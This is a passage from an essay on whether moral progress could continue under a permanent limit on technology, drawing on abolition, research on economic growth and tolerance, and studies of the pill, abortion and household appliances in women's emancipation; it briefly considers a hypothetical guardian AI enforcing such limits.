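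Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", though he accepts that nobody can prove this. Slavery was profitable, and he knows of no slaveholding society that gave it up because it had had enough. People had moral doubts about slavery for centuries before a large movement formed to oppose it everywhere. Roman lawyers and their medieval successors held that slavery was against natural law, and in the sixteenth century the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans.

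If Brown is right, the idea that slavery is wrong existed for centuries before anyone acted on it at scale, and the delay had more to do with politics than with a lack of technology.

### What the campaigners used

Most of the campaigners' tools were old. In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker committee formed in London. The Quakers were a Protestant group that had already turned against slaveholding by its own members. Thomas Clarkson rode from port to port collecting evidence from sailors. In 1789 the committee published an engraving of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing hundreds of people packed into its decks. The picture worked as the last of Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms would suggest, by showing British people something they had never seen, but European printers had been making engravings since the fifteenth century.

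Former slaves supplied much of the most persuasive testimony. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography, published in 1789, went through nine editions in his lifetime. After Parliament rejected abolition in 1791, a pamphlet urging people to give up slave-grown sugar sold about 70,000 copies in four months. The next year, the House of Commons received 519 petitions against the slave trade with about 390,000 signatures. Very few of the signers could vote.

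The early campaign against the slave trade printed its material on hand presses similar to Gutenberg's. The steam press first printed a newspaper in 1814, seven years after Britain banned the trade, so it helped only the later campaign for emancipation. Better roads, faster mail coaches and the growth of industrial towns did help the early campaign. Manchester had grown rich from new machines that spun cotton, including cotton grown by slaves. In 1788 it sent a petition against the slave trade with more than 10,000 names.

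The Dutch were also rich, urban and highly literate, with a long tradition of printing, but they had no comparable mass movement against slavery. They ended their slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and did not free the slaves in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Print therefore made a popular campaign possible but was not enough to produce one. Britain's religious organisation, its Parliament's openness to petitions and its political crisis over America explain more of the difference between the two countries.

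### The cotton gin

While the campaign in Britain was growing, an invention in the United States strengthened slavery. Short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew well away from the southern coast, has sticky seeds, and a worker needed about a day to remove them from one pound. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin that could clean about fifty pounds a day. American cotton production rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 2 billion in 1860, and the number of slaves grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million.

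The cotton gin greatly reduced the labour needed to clean cotton, so growing it became more profitable and planters wanted more slaves to plant and pick it. Other causes contributed too. British mills with new spinning machines needed far more cotton, and the American government was taking land from Native Americans on which planters could grow it. But the gin's effect shows that the change in costs Danaher and Sætra describe can also strengthen an immoral practice.

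Morals in the South also changed in a lasting way, and for the worse by any standard that counts abolition as progress. In the 1780s many leading southerners called slavery an evil that they did not know how to end. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina was calling it "a positive good". The profits from cotton gave southerners a strong reason to want to believe this. Political reactions to slave revolts and to abolitionists in the North also contributed to the change.

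New technology therefore helped both abolition and slavery. A ban on new machines in 1790 might have slowed the growth of the industrial towns where people signed petitions against slavery, but it would also have prevented the cotton gin.

### Could a society with fixed technology have abolished slavery?

If invention had stopped in 1750, Europeans would still have had printing presses, newspapers, ocean-going ships and a legal tradition in which slavery was against natural law. Quakers in Pennsylvania were already arguing against slaveholding, and in 1758 they warned members against buying and selling slaves. The campaign of 1787 did not depend on anything invented after 1750, so new technology was probably helpful but not necessary for the ban on the slave trade.

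Emancipation in 1833 is harder to judge. Parliament compensated slaveholders with £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and Britain might not have agreed to that without its industrial wealth. Philosophers have also suggested that people abandon an entrenched practice only when they see a workable alternative. Hopster and colleagues cite Nigel Pleasants, who argues that wage labour made abolition realistic by providing that alternative. Wage labour is much older than the steam engine, so the alternative would not have required new technology. Wage labour was also a poor substitute for slavery on the plantations. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half in the decade after emancipation, and planters in other colonies brought in indentured workers from India, many of whom they treated very badly.

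Slavery may be an unusually favourable case for moral progress under fixed technology. The practice was ancient, its victims could describe what it did to them, and nobody needed an instrument to see the harm. Some moral questions arise only after an invention, as the question of brain death did, and people without the invention lose little by not answering them. A permanent limit would do more damage where an existing practice causes harm that only new research could reveal, or where people will not give up the practice until someone invents a substitute. Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, might be such a substitute. Hopster and colleagues suggest that it could persuade people who would not accept a vegetarian diet to reject factory farming.

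The way an AI enforced the limits could also affect abolition more than the missing inventions would. A guardian AI that only stopped people from developing certain machines would not have interfered with pamphlets, petitions or sugar boycotts. But the revolt in Saint-Domingue destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas, and a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which may have involved 60,000 slaves, helped to persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. An AI that also kept the peace would have put down both revolts. It could have ended slavery sooner if it had stopped the slaveholders' violence instead, but an AI built to the morals of 1750 would have considered whipping slaves lawful and punished them for revolting.

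## Economic growth, stagnation and tolerance

A permanent limit on technology could also affect morals by slowing the growth of people's incomes. New technology is the main source of long-run economic growth, and some economists think people are more tolerant and democratic while they are getting richer. If so, a society that stopped inventing might slowly become less tolerant and democratic, even if people remained free to publish, petition and protest.

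### Friedman's argument

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, starts from evidence that people judge their standard of living by comparing it with their own or their family's past and with that of their neighbours and colleagues. He assumes that satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other. People whose lives are improving, and who expect this to continue, therefore care less about staying ahead of others and have less reason to shut out immigrants, discriminate against minorities or resent help for the poor. When incomes stop rising, people can feel better off only by overtaking others.

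Friedman's argument depends on growth rather than wealth. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that people get used to any permanent situation, so a high income that never changed would soon stop pleasing anyone. Friedman concludes that no society, however rich, is safe once most of its citizens lose their sense of getting ahead. The gains also have to reach the majority. Between 1973 and 1993, American income per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year, but the median family's income grew by only 0.3 per cent a year.

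His most detailed case is American attitudes to immigrants. The anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s largely disappeared during the industrial expansion after the Civil War. Hostility returned in the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s, then eased when growth resumed after 1900. Two downturns after the First World War preceded the laws restricting immigration in 1921 and 1924, and Congress reopened immigration in 1965, during a long boom. In Europe, he points to Britain's race relations reforms of the 1960s, which also came in good times, and to the Nazis, who won less than 3 per cent of the German vote in 1928, before the Depression.

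Friedman admits one major exception. The Depression made American society more open and its democracy stronger in the 1930s, the decade of Roosevelt's New Deal. He suggests that hardship was so widespread that people felt they all shared the same plight. He claims only a general tendency, and also lists Bismarck's social insurance in the 1880s and the French labour reforms of the 1930s as counterexamples.

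Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) argues that growth tends to make societies more tolerant, but a general tendency leaves a lot of room for choosing cases. Alabama, Virginia and Georgia took the vote from most of their Black citizens between 1901 and 1908, in the same years of renewed growth in which Friedman finds Americans welcoming immigrants. Congress reaffirmed the national immigration quotas in 1952, during the post-war boom. Will Wilkinson's review of the book praised its scholarship but complained of "theoretical fragility".

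### Security instead of growth

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel give more weight to security in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) and later work. In their account, people who grow up unsure of food, income or safety tend to value order and loyalty to their own group, while people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about choosing how to live and are more willing to let others do the same. Welzel calls this second set of values emancipative, and measures them with twelve questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as women's equality, homosexuality, divorce and free speech. The survey has covered about a hundred countries.

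Inglehart and Welzel think people form their basic values mostly before adulthood, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If growth stopped in a country that had become secure only recently, tolerance should keep rising for decades and then level off. Their account, like Buchanan and Powell's account of inclusive morality, depends more on lasting safety than on new inventions.

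Recent American history fits Inglehart and Welzel's theory better than Friedman's. According to the Census Bureau, real median household income in 2014 was about 7 per cent below its 1999 peak. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Gallup that same-sex marriage should be legally valid rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Friedman could reply that stagnation made Americans less tolerant in other ways, for example towards immigrants. Inglehart and Welzel's theory is also open to doubt, because secure countries tend to have better schools, larger cities and older democracies, any of which might explain their values.

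### Growing up without growth

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that when one person or group gains, another usually loses. The anthropologist George Foster described this outlook in rural Mexico in the 1960s and thought many other societies shared it. The belief is largely correct in an economy that never grows.

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains come at another's expense, with questions about countries, ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens and non-citizens. Older Americans, who grew up while the incomes of the poorer half were rising quickly, thought in less zero-sum terms than younger ones. Age alone might explain this difference, so the researchers also examined World Values Survey answers from 91,029 adults in many countries. People whose country's economy had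 grown faster during their first 20 years of life were less zero-sum, after allowing for age, country and year of birth.

The effect is statistically clear but small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score falls by 0.372 times the yearly growth rate. Someone who grew up with 2 per cent growth would therefore score 0.372 × 0.02 = 0.007 lower than someone who grew up with none, or 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. The international survey asked only one relevant question, so it may miss part of the change, but an effect this small is weak support for the idea that stagnation alone would transform a society's morals.

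Zero-sum thinking also has mixed consequences. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinkers want tighter limits on immigration, as Friedman would expect. But these people also favour more redistribution, universal health care and affirmative action for women and Black Americans. Friedman expects this kind of generosity to come from growth. Stagnation might therefore lead people to share more with fellow citizens and less with outsiders. That would fit the 1930s fairly well, when the United States created its public pension system but admitted few refugees from Nazi Germany.

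Americans whose families had risen economically relative to others were less likely to believe that one group gains only at another's expense, while a fall in relative position made little difference to this belief. Families can rise relative to others without economic growth, so a static society with open schools and careers might keep some of this benefit. But a family that falls behind others in a growing economy may still be richer than before, whereas without growth it would be poorer and might resent the fall much more.

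### Crashes and recessions

A sudden economic loss can affect politics differently from slow growth. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *The political aftermath of financial crises*, collected results from more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about a third on average, which would take a party from 6 to 8 per cent. The far left did not make similar gains. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years.

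Other recessions, even very deep ones, led to significantly less political instability. Funke and colleagues suggest that people see a financial crisis as the inexcusable result of bad policy and favouritism, and resent the bailouts that follow. If so, a lack of growth would not produce the same anger by itself. But people would know that somebody had imposed a permanent limit, and might blame those responsible as they blamed bankers after a financial crisis.

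The evidence on recessions and racial prejudice is mixed. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported a correlation of about −0.7 between cotton prices and lynchings in the American South from 1882 to 1930. When Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich (1998) extended the data into the Depression, the link largely disappeared, because farm incomes collapsed without a matching surge in lynchings. They also found no link between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City from 1987 to 1995.

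Emily Bianchi, Erika Hall and Sarah Lee (2018) looked for milder signs of prejudice and found that, during downturns, White Americans reported cooler feelings towards Black Americans and Black musicians had fewer hits. These studies compare good years with bad ones, so they show little about how people would feel once they stopped expecting good years.

### Whether income brings democracy

Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies, but the same historical causes might have made them both rich and democratic. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested this possibility using democracy scores from 0 to 1 for 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. In a simple comparison, a country with 10 per cent more income scored about 0.007 higher five years later.

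Acemoglu and colleagues then added country fixed effects, which remove the influence of permanent differences between countries. This let them test whether a country such as Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer, rather than comparing it with the United States. The coefficient on income fell from 0.072 to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, so it was indistinguishable from zero. They found no link between income and democracy over the past hundred years either, but they did find one over five hundred years, which they attribute to countries taking different paths at critical moments such as colonisation.

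Other researchers dispute this result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to find no effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect of income on democracy. Treisman (2015), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, finds that development does lead to democracy, but mostly over 10 to 20 years, because the transition tends to come only after a dictator has left office. In the short run, faster growth helps a dictator stay in power.

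The fixed-effects test also excludes anything that happens to all countries at once. A worldwide limit would slow growth in many countries at the same time, so these results cannot rule out an effect on democracy.

Temporary falls in income have sometimes helped democracy in Africa. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall in 41 sub-Saharan countries to identify falls in income that politics had not caused. A temporary fall of 1 per cent raised the yearly chance that an autocracy became a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, from its usual 3.6 per cent. They explain that people have less to lose by protesting when the harvest fails. Rulers then have to offer lasting reforms, because protesters know that rulers can easily break other promises once the rains return. Madagascar, for example, moved to free elections after a severe drought in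 1990. The effect did not appear in countries with small farming sectors, where income depends less on rain.

Economic crises can also destroy democracy. Debowicz et al. (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, contrast the dictatorships that followed crises between the world wars with the Arab Spring, when protesters overthrew dictators. Crises seem to endanger the government in power, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship.

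*Economic Development and Democracy* argues that development leads to democracy when something disrupts the old regime, such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a change of leader. A guardian AI that kept the world peaceful and prosperous might prevent most crises and wars. That stability would protect democracies, but it would also protect dictatorships, because a dictator's opponents would have to wait for him to die or leave office.

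### How much growth a broad limit would remove

The economist Charles Jones explains why long-run growth in income per person depends on new ideas. Suppose workers get more machines but nobody invents better ones. In a standard model,

output per worker = *A* × (machines per worker)^(1/3)

where *A* stands for the state of technology. Doubling the machines raises output by only about 26 per cent, because a farm's second tractor adds less than its first. But the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Eventually replacement uses up everything people save, and growth stops unless *A* rises. Only one farm at a time can use a tractor, but every farm can use a better design for one, so a single new idea can raise output everywhere.

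Growth might fade even without a limit on technology. Finding ideas at a steady rate has taken more and more researchers, and Jones has shown that if populations shrink, knowledge and living standards could eventually level off. A limit would not be responsible for all of that stagnation. But AI systems might otherwise replace the missing researchers, and a rule like the MIRI draft would make that much harder.

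Even under a broad limit, poorer countries could keep growing by adopting technology that richer ones already use. If a country's income is a fraction *s* of a richer country's and grows at a rate *g* while the richer country's stays flat, it catches up in ln(1/*s*)/*g* years. World Bank figures for 2024 put average world income at roughly $24,000 per person, adjusted for local prices, against about $86,000 in the United States. That is about 28 per cent, so at 2 per cent growth a year the world average would reach the 2024 American level in about 64 years.

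| | Income as a share of the US level, 2024 (approximate) | Years to catch up at 2% growth | Years at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 57 | 28 |
| World average | 28% | 64 | 32 |
| India | 13% | 102 | 51 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6% | 141 | 70 |

Countries usually slow down as they approach the frontier, and some never get close. The economist Robert Barro found that under good conditions, countries close about 2 per cent of the gap each year. At that rate, average world income would grow by 2.5 per cent a year at first. After 64 years it would be about 70 per cent of the American level and growing by only 0.7 per cent a year. Most of the world could therefore keep growing for decades under a broad limit, but the halt would affect the richest countries almost at once.

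Governments in those countries could still raise most people's incomes for a while by reducing inequality. Friedman reports that the richest fifth of American households increased their share of national income from 42.6 per cent in 1968 to 50.4 per cent in 2005. Reversing that over twenty years would raise everyone else's income by about 0.7 per cent a year, even without growth. This would work only once, and the richest fifth would resist it. But Friedman also expects inequality to narrow when technological change slows, because workers have time to learn the skills employers want. His argument therefore implies that slower innovation could help the majority as well as hurt it.

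### Why banning one technology rarely stops growth

A narrow limit would reduce growth far less than a broad one. American nuclear power is a partial precedent, although Congress never banned it. Rising costs, stricter regulation and weak demand for electricity stopped utilities from ordering new reactors after 1978, and the first reactor planned and built after that date began commercial operation in 2023. Over the same 45 years, real American income per person more than doubled. Existing reactors kept running, and utilities burned more coal and gas, which added considerable pollution.

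The economist Charles Hulten devised a rule for estimating such losses. When a small industry becomes slightly less efficient, national output falls by roughly the percentage rise in the industry's costs multiplied by its sales as a share of national output. Americans spend about 2 per cent of national output on electricity. If losing one source of power raised the cost of electricity by 20 per cent, output would fall by about 0.4 per cent, or about ten weeks of normal growth.

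The rule is unreliable for large changes and for tools that many industries use to invent other things. A ban on electricity would reduce output by far more than 2 per cent. Restrictions on general-purpose AI fall between these cases. American income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century without such AI, so the MIRI draft would leave many older sources of growth in place. But it could prevent much future growth if those sources are declining and AI would have replaced them.

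### A world that is rich, static and calm

A broad limit might eventually produce a world in which nearly everyone is rich, incomes have stopped growing and crises are rare. The research on financial crises, recessions and droughts concerns sudden losses, which that world would mostly avoid. Inglehart and Welzel's theory ties tolerance to the level of security, which would be high, so it predicts that tolerance would last. Friedman's history and Chinoy and colleagues' international result concern growth, and give some reason to expect that people would become more suspicious of each other without it.

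No modern country has been rich and static for generations. Japan comes closest, with average growth per person of less than 1 per cent a year since the early 1990s. Yet in surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Japanese people who thought society should accept homosexuality rose from 54 per cent in 2002 to 68 per cent in 2019. Nationalist parties stayed small for decades, although Sanseito, which campaigned on the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house in July 2025. Japan is only a rough guide to a static society, because it still had some growth and also had a banking crisis in the 1990s.

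If growing up in a stagnant economy makes people less tolerant, the change would appear slowly. The first people to spend their whole childhood under the limit would reach adulthood about twenty years after it began, and would need decades more to become a majority of voters. Surveys in the first generation could therefore show little decline in tolerance even if Friedman were right.

Introducing a broad limit could itself cause a financial crisis. Investors value a company partly by how fast they expect its profits to grow. If a share pays $1 next year, its payments grow by 2 per cent a year and investors require a 6 per cent return, it is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02) = $25. With no growth it is worth 1/0.06, or about $17, a fall of a third. Investors might accept lower returns in a static economy, which would make the fall smaller. But if governments announced the limit without warning, highly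 indebted banks and companies could fail, and people might judge the limit in the years after a crisis, when the far right has gained most from past crises. Phasing the limit in would give investors time to adjust, but it would also give people longer to develop the dangerous technologies.

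## Contraception, household technology and women's emancipation

National income combines the effects of thousands of inventions, so studies of growth can't show how any one of them changed people's morals. Economists can measure the effects of the birth control pill and household appliances more precisely by comparing women who had them with similar women who got them later.

In 1900 about 5 per cent of married American women worked for pay, and by 1980 about half did. Opinions also changed: in a 1936 Gallup poll, only 18 per cent of Americans thought a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her, while by 1998 about 80 per cent approved. This was progress by any standard that gives women the same moral standing as men. Whether similar progress could continue under a permanent limit on technology depends on how much these changes relied on new technology.

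### How state laws created an experiment

The pill went on sale in the United States as a contraceptive in 1960, but in most states an unmarried woman under 21 could not get it without her parents' consent. States changed this at different times, often by lowering the general age of majority from 21 to 18. Many lowered it because of the Vietnam War, since men old enough to be drafted seemed old enough to vote. Women born in 1951, for example, could legally get the pill at 18 in Maine but not until 20 in Maryland (Deneault 2024, *Power of the Pill?*).

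Researchers use these differences as a natural experiment. Suppose the share of women who married before 23 fell from 50 to 40 per cent in states that changed their laws early, and from 50 to 44 per cent in the rest. The estimated effect of early access would be 4 points, the difference between a 10-point fall and a 6-point fall. The estimate is valid only if the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without the change in the law.

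Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used this method to study careers. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. They argue that the pill made long professional training easier for women to take on in two ways. A woman could begin her training with less fear that a pregnancy would end it. And once many couples were putting off marriage, she could wait too without finding that most of the men she might have married were taken. They also concluded that the pill raised the age at which women first married.

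*More Power to the Pill* (Bailey, 2006) found that women with legal access to the pill before 21 were less likely to have a child before 22, were more likely to do paid work, and worked more hours a year. *The Opt-In Revolution?* (Bailey, Hershbein and Miller, 2012) estimated that early access raised a woman's hourly wage by 8 per cent by the time she was 50. It also estimated that the pill accounts for 10 per cent of the narrowing of the gender pay gap in the 1980s and 30 per cent in the 1990s.

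### The pill or abortion

All these results depend on knowing when each state's law changed. The economist Caitlin Myers pointed out in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012) that four earlier studies disagreed about the date for 35 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. She worked out the dates again from statutes, court rulings, attorneys general's opinions and old newspapers. Her dates differed from Goldin and Katz's for 27 states and from Bailey's for 20. In Goldin and Katz's data, college graduates with early access had been 2 percentage points less likely to marry before 23. With Myers's dates, this effect fell to almost exactly zero.

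Earlier studies had also mostly left out young women's right to consent to an abortion, which many states granted at about the same time as access to the pill. A study that tracks only one of these changes may credit it with the effects of both. When Myers separated them, she found little sign that the pill had delayed marriage or motherhood, but large effects from abortion:

| Law on abortion, compared with a ban | First birth before 19 | First marriage before 19 | "Shotgun" marriage before 19 |
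|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, but minors need a parent's consent | −2.8 points | −4.1 points | −3.2 points |
| Legal, and minors can consent | −5.0 points | −5.5 points | −5.6 points |

A shotgun marriage here is one followed by a birth within eight months. The similar figures in the second row suggest that abortion delayed marriage mainly by reducing the number of couples who married because of a pregnancy.

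Myers reached the same conclusion in the published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). A 2017 post of the same name on the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the paper's estimates that legal and accessible abortion reduced first births before 19 by 34 per cent, first marriages by 19 per cent and shotgun marriages by 63 per cent.

The pill may have had so little effect on births because more teenagers began to have sex. Of women born in 1950, 34 per cent had sex before they were 18, compared with 47 per cent of those born in 1955. The chance of pregnancy for each sexually active teenager would have had to fall by 28 per cent to keep the total number of pregnancies the same.

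The pill did seem to matter where abortion was hard to get. In 1971, two years before the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide, 42 per cent of legal abortions were for women who had travelled from another state. When Myers left out states close to a legal provider in another state, access to the pill reduced births before age 19 by 2.4 percentage points, and access to abortion reduced them by 6.4.

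Figures for the whole population also suggest that abortion had a large effect. EconoFact, where economists explain policy research, reports that birth rates in five states that legalised abortion early fell by about 5 per cent relative to other states in 1971. The difference reversed in 1974, once women in the other states could get abortions too.

If Myers is right, legalising abortion did more to delay marriage and motherhood than the pill did. Women had ended pregnancies for thousands of years, and by the 1940s doctors with antibiotics could do it fairly safely, so a society whose technology stopped advancing in 1950 could still have legalised abortion.

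### Whether newer studies settle the dispute

Several later studies cast doubt on the pill's effects on education and careers as well. *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement* (Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues, 2020) used earnings records of American women. With Myers's dates, early access to the pill had no statistically clear effect on years of education. It made women about 5 percentage points more likely to hold a job covered by Social Security in their late twenties and early thirties, though some of them may have moved from jobs that weren't covered. The study found no gain in women's wages in their fifties.

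Using a standard model, Deneault estimated that early access raised the share of women with a college degree by half a percentage point, from an average of about 26 per cent. The effect disappeared when she used newer statistical methods designed for laws that take effect at different times. She also found that women's education was already following a different trend in states that legalised abortion early, which makes these laws a poor test of abortion's effect on education.

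*Effects of Confidential Access to Oral Contraception in Late Adolescence* (Cragun, 2025) reports no detectable effect of the pill on women's earnings, employment or education at any age. Cragun traces the earlier positive results to a restriction in the researchers' statistical model.

Two other studies suggest otherwise. One of them, *The Multigenerational Effects of Legal Access to the Pill on Infant Health* (Noghanibehambari, Slusky and colleagues, 2026), examined the grandchildren of women who could get the pill as minors. These grandchildren were 12 to 16 grams heavier at birth, mainly in Black families, and the researchers think one reason is that their grandmothers had put off having children. Myers had found no sign that the pill delayed births among Black women. The new result reopens that question but doesn't settle it, because the gain is under half a per cent of a typical baby's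 weight and the explanation involves many steps over two generations.

Sweden introduced the pill while it still had a national ban on abortion, which makes the pill's effects easier to separate from those of abortion. *Contraceptive access and teen childbearing* (Ragan, 2025) reports that small differences in the cost of getting the pill there could have large effects on births to teenagers. This fits Myers's result for states far from a legal abortion provider, and both findings suggest that the pill matters most to women who have no other way to avoid a birth.

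None of the studies based on American consent laws can show what would have happened without the pill, because they compare women who could get it at 18 with women who had to wait until they were 20 or 21, or marry. Deneault suggests that having access at all may matter more than having it two years earlier. Even researchers disagreed about what the laws allowed, so many young women probably did not know their rights. A girl might also plan a longer education because she knows she will be able to control when she has children, whatever the law allows at 18. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, calls this an expectation effect. It would have reached girls in every state at once, so there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.

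### Did appliances free women for paid work?

In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argue that household appliances were responsible for much of women's emancipation. They describe a trial from the 1940s in which a farmer's wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with an electric machine.

In a model by Greenwood and his colleagues, each family decides whether to buy appliances and whether the wife should take a job. Suppose a washing machine costs $50 a year to own and saves four hours a week, or 208 hours a year. The family gains by buying it if an hour of the wife's time is worth more than about 24 cents. If the price halves, that threshold falls to about 12 cents. As appliances get cheaper, more families buy them and more wives have time for a job. The researchers calculate that this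 effect could explain more than half of the twentieth-century rise in married women's employment.

But higher wages for women can also lead families to buy appliances. If employers start paying women 30 cents an hour instead of 20, more families will buy the $50 machine even though its price hasn't changed. Appliance ownership and women's employment would then rise together because higher pay caused both.

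Records of how women spent their time also fit the theory poorly. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that machines often replaced the work of husbands, children and servants. Gas stoves saved men from chopping wood, for example, while women who had once sent their laundry out began to wash it at home. Families also came to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. The economist Valerie Ramey (2009) used old time-use surveys to estimate that women aged 18 to 64 did only about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, although most American homes had a refrigerator and a washing machine by 1965. Their weekly housework fell by about twelve more hours between 1965 and 2005, when women were taking jobs in large numbers.

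Greenwood's theory could still hold if appliances let one woman without servants do the housework that had once taken several people. Her own hours might hardly change, but if she took a job, she could cut them and still keep the house liveable. On this view, appliances made paid work possible for married women, but something else led them to take it up.

Daniele Coen-Pirani, Alexis León and Steven Lugauer (2010) used American census data for 1960 and 1970 to test whether household appliances led more married women to take jobs. A married woman might buy a washing machine because she has found a job, so they used ownership among single women in the same state, whose employment was not rising in that decade, to estimate how easily she could get one. They found that the spread of appliances contributed to the rise in married women's employment.

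Electrification is another test. After apartheid, South Africa's power company connected many rural communities, which was cheaper on flat land than on steep land. Taryn Dinkelman (2011) used this difference to estimate that electricity raised women's employment by about 9 percentage points within five years. However, women's wages fell while men's earnings rose. In Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered cheap connections to randomly chosen rural communities. They found little economic effect over the next few years, perhaps because most households were too poor to buy many electrical appliances.

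Daniela Vidart (2024) thinks electricity changed American women's lives mainly outside the home. In her account, it created more jobs for skilled workers, which gave girls a reason to stay in school and later take those jobs. In her model, this accounts for a quarter of the rise in women's employment between 1880 and 1960. The model also fits the slow fall in housework that Ramey found.

Medical advances may have mattered as much as household appliances. In 1930, nearly 7 American women died from pregnancy or childbirth for every 1,000 live births, and many more were left with lasting injuries. By 1960, after antibiotics and blood transfusions became routine, fewer than 0.4 died. Over the same period, infant formula made it easier for someone other than the mother to feed a baby, which takes almost 19 hours a week if a newborn feeds eight times a day for twenty minutes. Stefania Albanesi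 and Claudia Olivetti (2016) conclude from a model that these two changes were essential to the rise in employment among married women of childbearing age between 1930 and 1960.

The Albanesi-Olivetti, Greenwood and Vidart models each explain a large part of roughly the same rise. Their estimates can't simply be added together, because each model was built to test one cause and mostly leaves out the others.

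### Who could use the technology

American women needed political change before they could use the pill, and activists helped to create it. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which made it a crime to send contraceptives through the post, and many states added their own bans. These laws were permanent limits on a technology. Margaret Sanger, who opened an illegal birth control clinic in Brooklyn in 1916, later urged the biologist Gregory Pincus to develop a contraceptive pill. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy campaigner for women's right to vote, paid for most of the research. Massachusetts, where Pincus worked, still banned contraception, so in 1956 his team began large trials in Puerto Rico. They told the poor women who took part little about the risks.

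The US Supreme Court struck down the last state ban on contraception for married couples in 1965 and gave unmarried people the same right in 1972. Courts and legislatures could reverse such changes. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and Tuerkheimer (2025) warns in *Threats to Contraception* that legal and cultural measures that may look unrelated are gradually putting contraception at risk as well.

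Household appliances could not help a married woman get or keep a paid job if employers' rules barred her from it. In 1942, 87 per cent of American school boards refused to hire married women as teachers, and some schools dismissed teachers who married. Most of these rules disappeared in the 1950s, partly because schools and offices were short of staff, and Congress banned sex discrimination in employment in 1964.

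Japan shows that the same devices can coexist with different norms. Abortion had been legal there since 1948, and by 1979 nearly every home had a washing machine and a refrigerator. Yet in a government survey that year, more than 70 per cent of people agreed that husbands should work outside the home and wives should look after it. By 2019 only 35 per cent agreed. Japan approved the low-dose pill in 1999, but few women have ever used it, so neither the pill nor the basic appliances can easily explain the change.

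East German households had fewer and worse appliances than West German ones, but more East German women worked. By the late 1980s about 90 per cent of East German women of working age had a job or were in training, compared with just over half in the West. The East German state wanted women's labour and provided nurseries. Until 1977, West German law allowed a wife to take a job only if it was compatible with her duties to her family. The comparison is imperfect because more women had worked in the eastern regions even before the country was divided.

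### From behaviour to beliefs

To show that these technologies caused moral change, researchers would have to trace three steps: women get the technology, they use it to live differently, and people then change their views on what women may do. Nearly all studies of the pill and household appliances cover only the first two. They measure marriages, births, degrees and jobs because censuses record these. Few surveys asked the same people about their moral views before and after they got a washing machine.

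Beliefs don't follow automatically from behaviour. Many poor women have always worked for pay, and their neighbours often pitied them for it. Beliefs can also change behaviour. In the mid-1960s about four-fifths of Americans already told pollsters that birth control information should be available to anyone who wanted it, before most unmarried women under 21 could legally get the pill.

Some evidence supports the last step. Raquel Fernández, Alessandra Fogli and Claudia Olivetti (2004) found that American men whose mothers had worked were more likely to have wives who worked. To check that this wasn't just a difference between families, they compared states, because more women took jobs during the Second World War in states that sent a larger share of their men to fight. Women who later married men from the generation raised in those states were also more likely to work. The most likely explanation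 is that these men had grown up seeing working mothers as normal, though the study measured whether their wives worked rather than the men's opinions.

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) surveyed women's attitudes in 180 Indian villages over three years, during which 21 villages got cable television. Within about a year, women in those 21 villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. Popular soap operas showed educated city women with jobs and small families, so these new images probably mattered more than the television sets. Some women may also have learned what answers educated interviewers wanted to hear.

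People can also change their behaviour after learning what others already believe. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, privately supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. These men were more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and a few months later their wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home. The experiment used a survey and an app, but people could have shared the same fact in a newspaper or a meeting.

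### What limits would have done to these inventions

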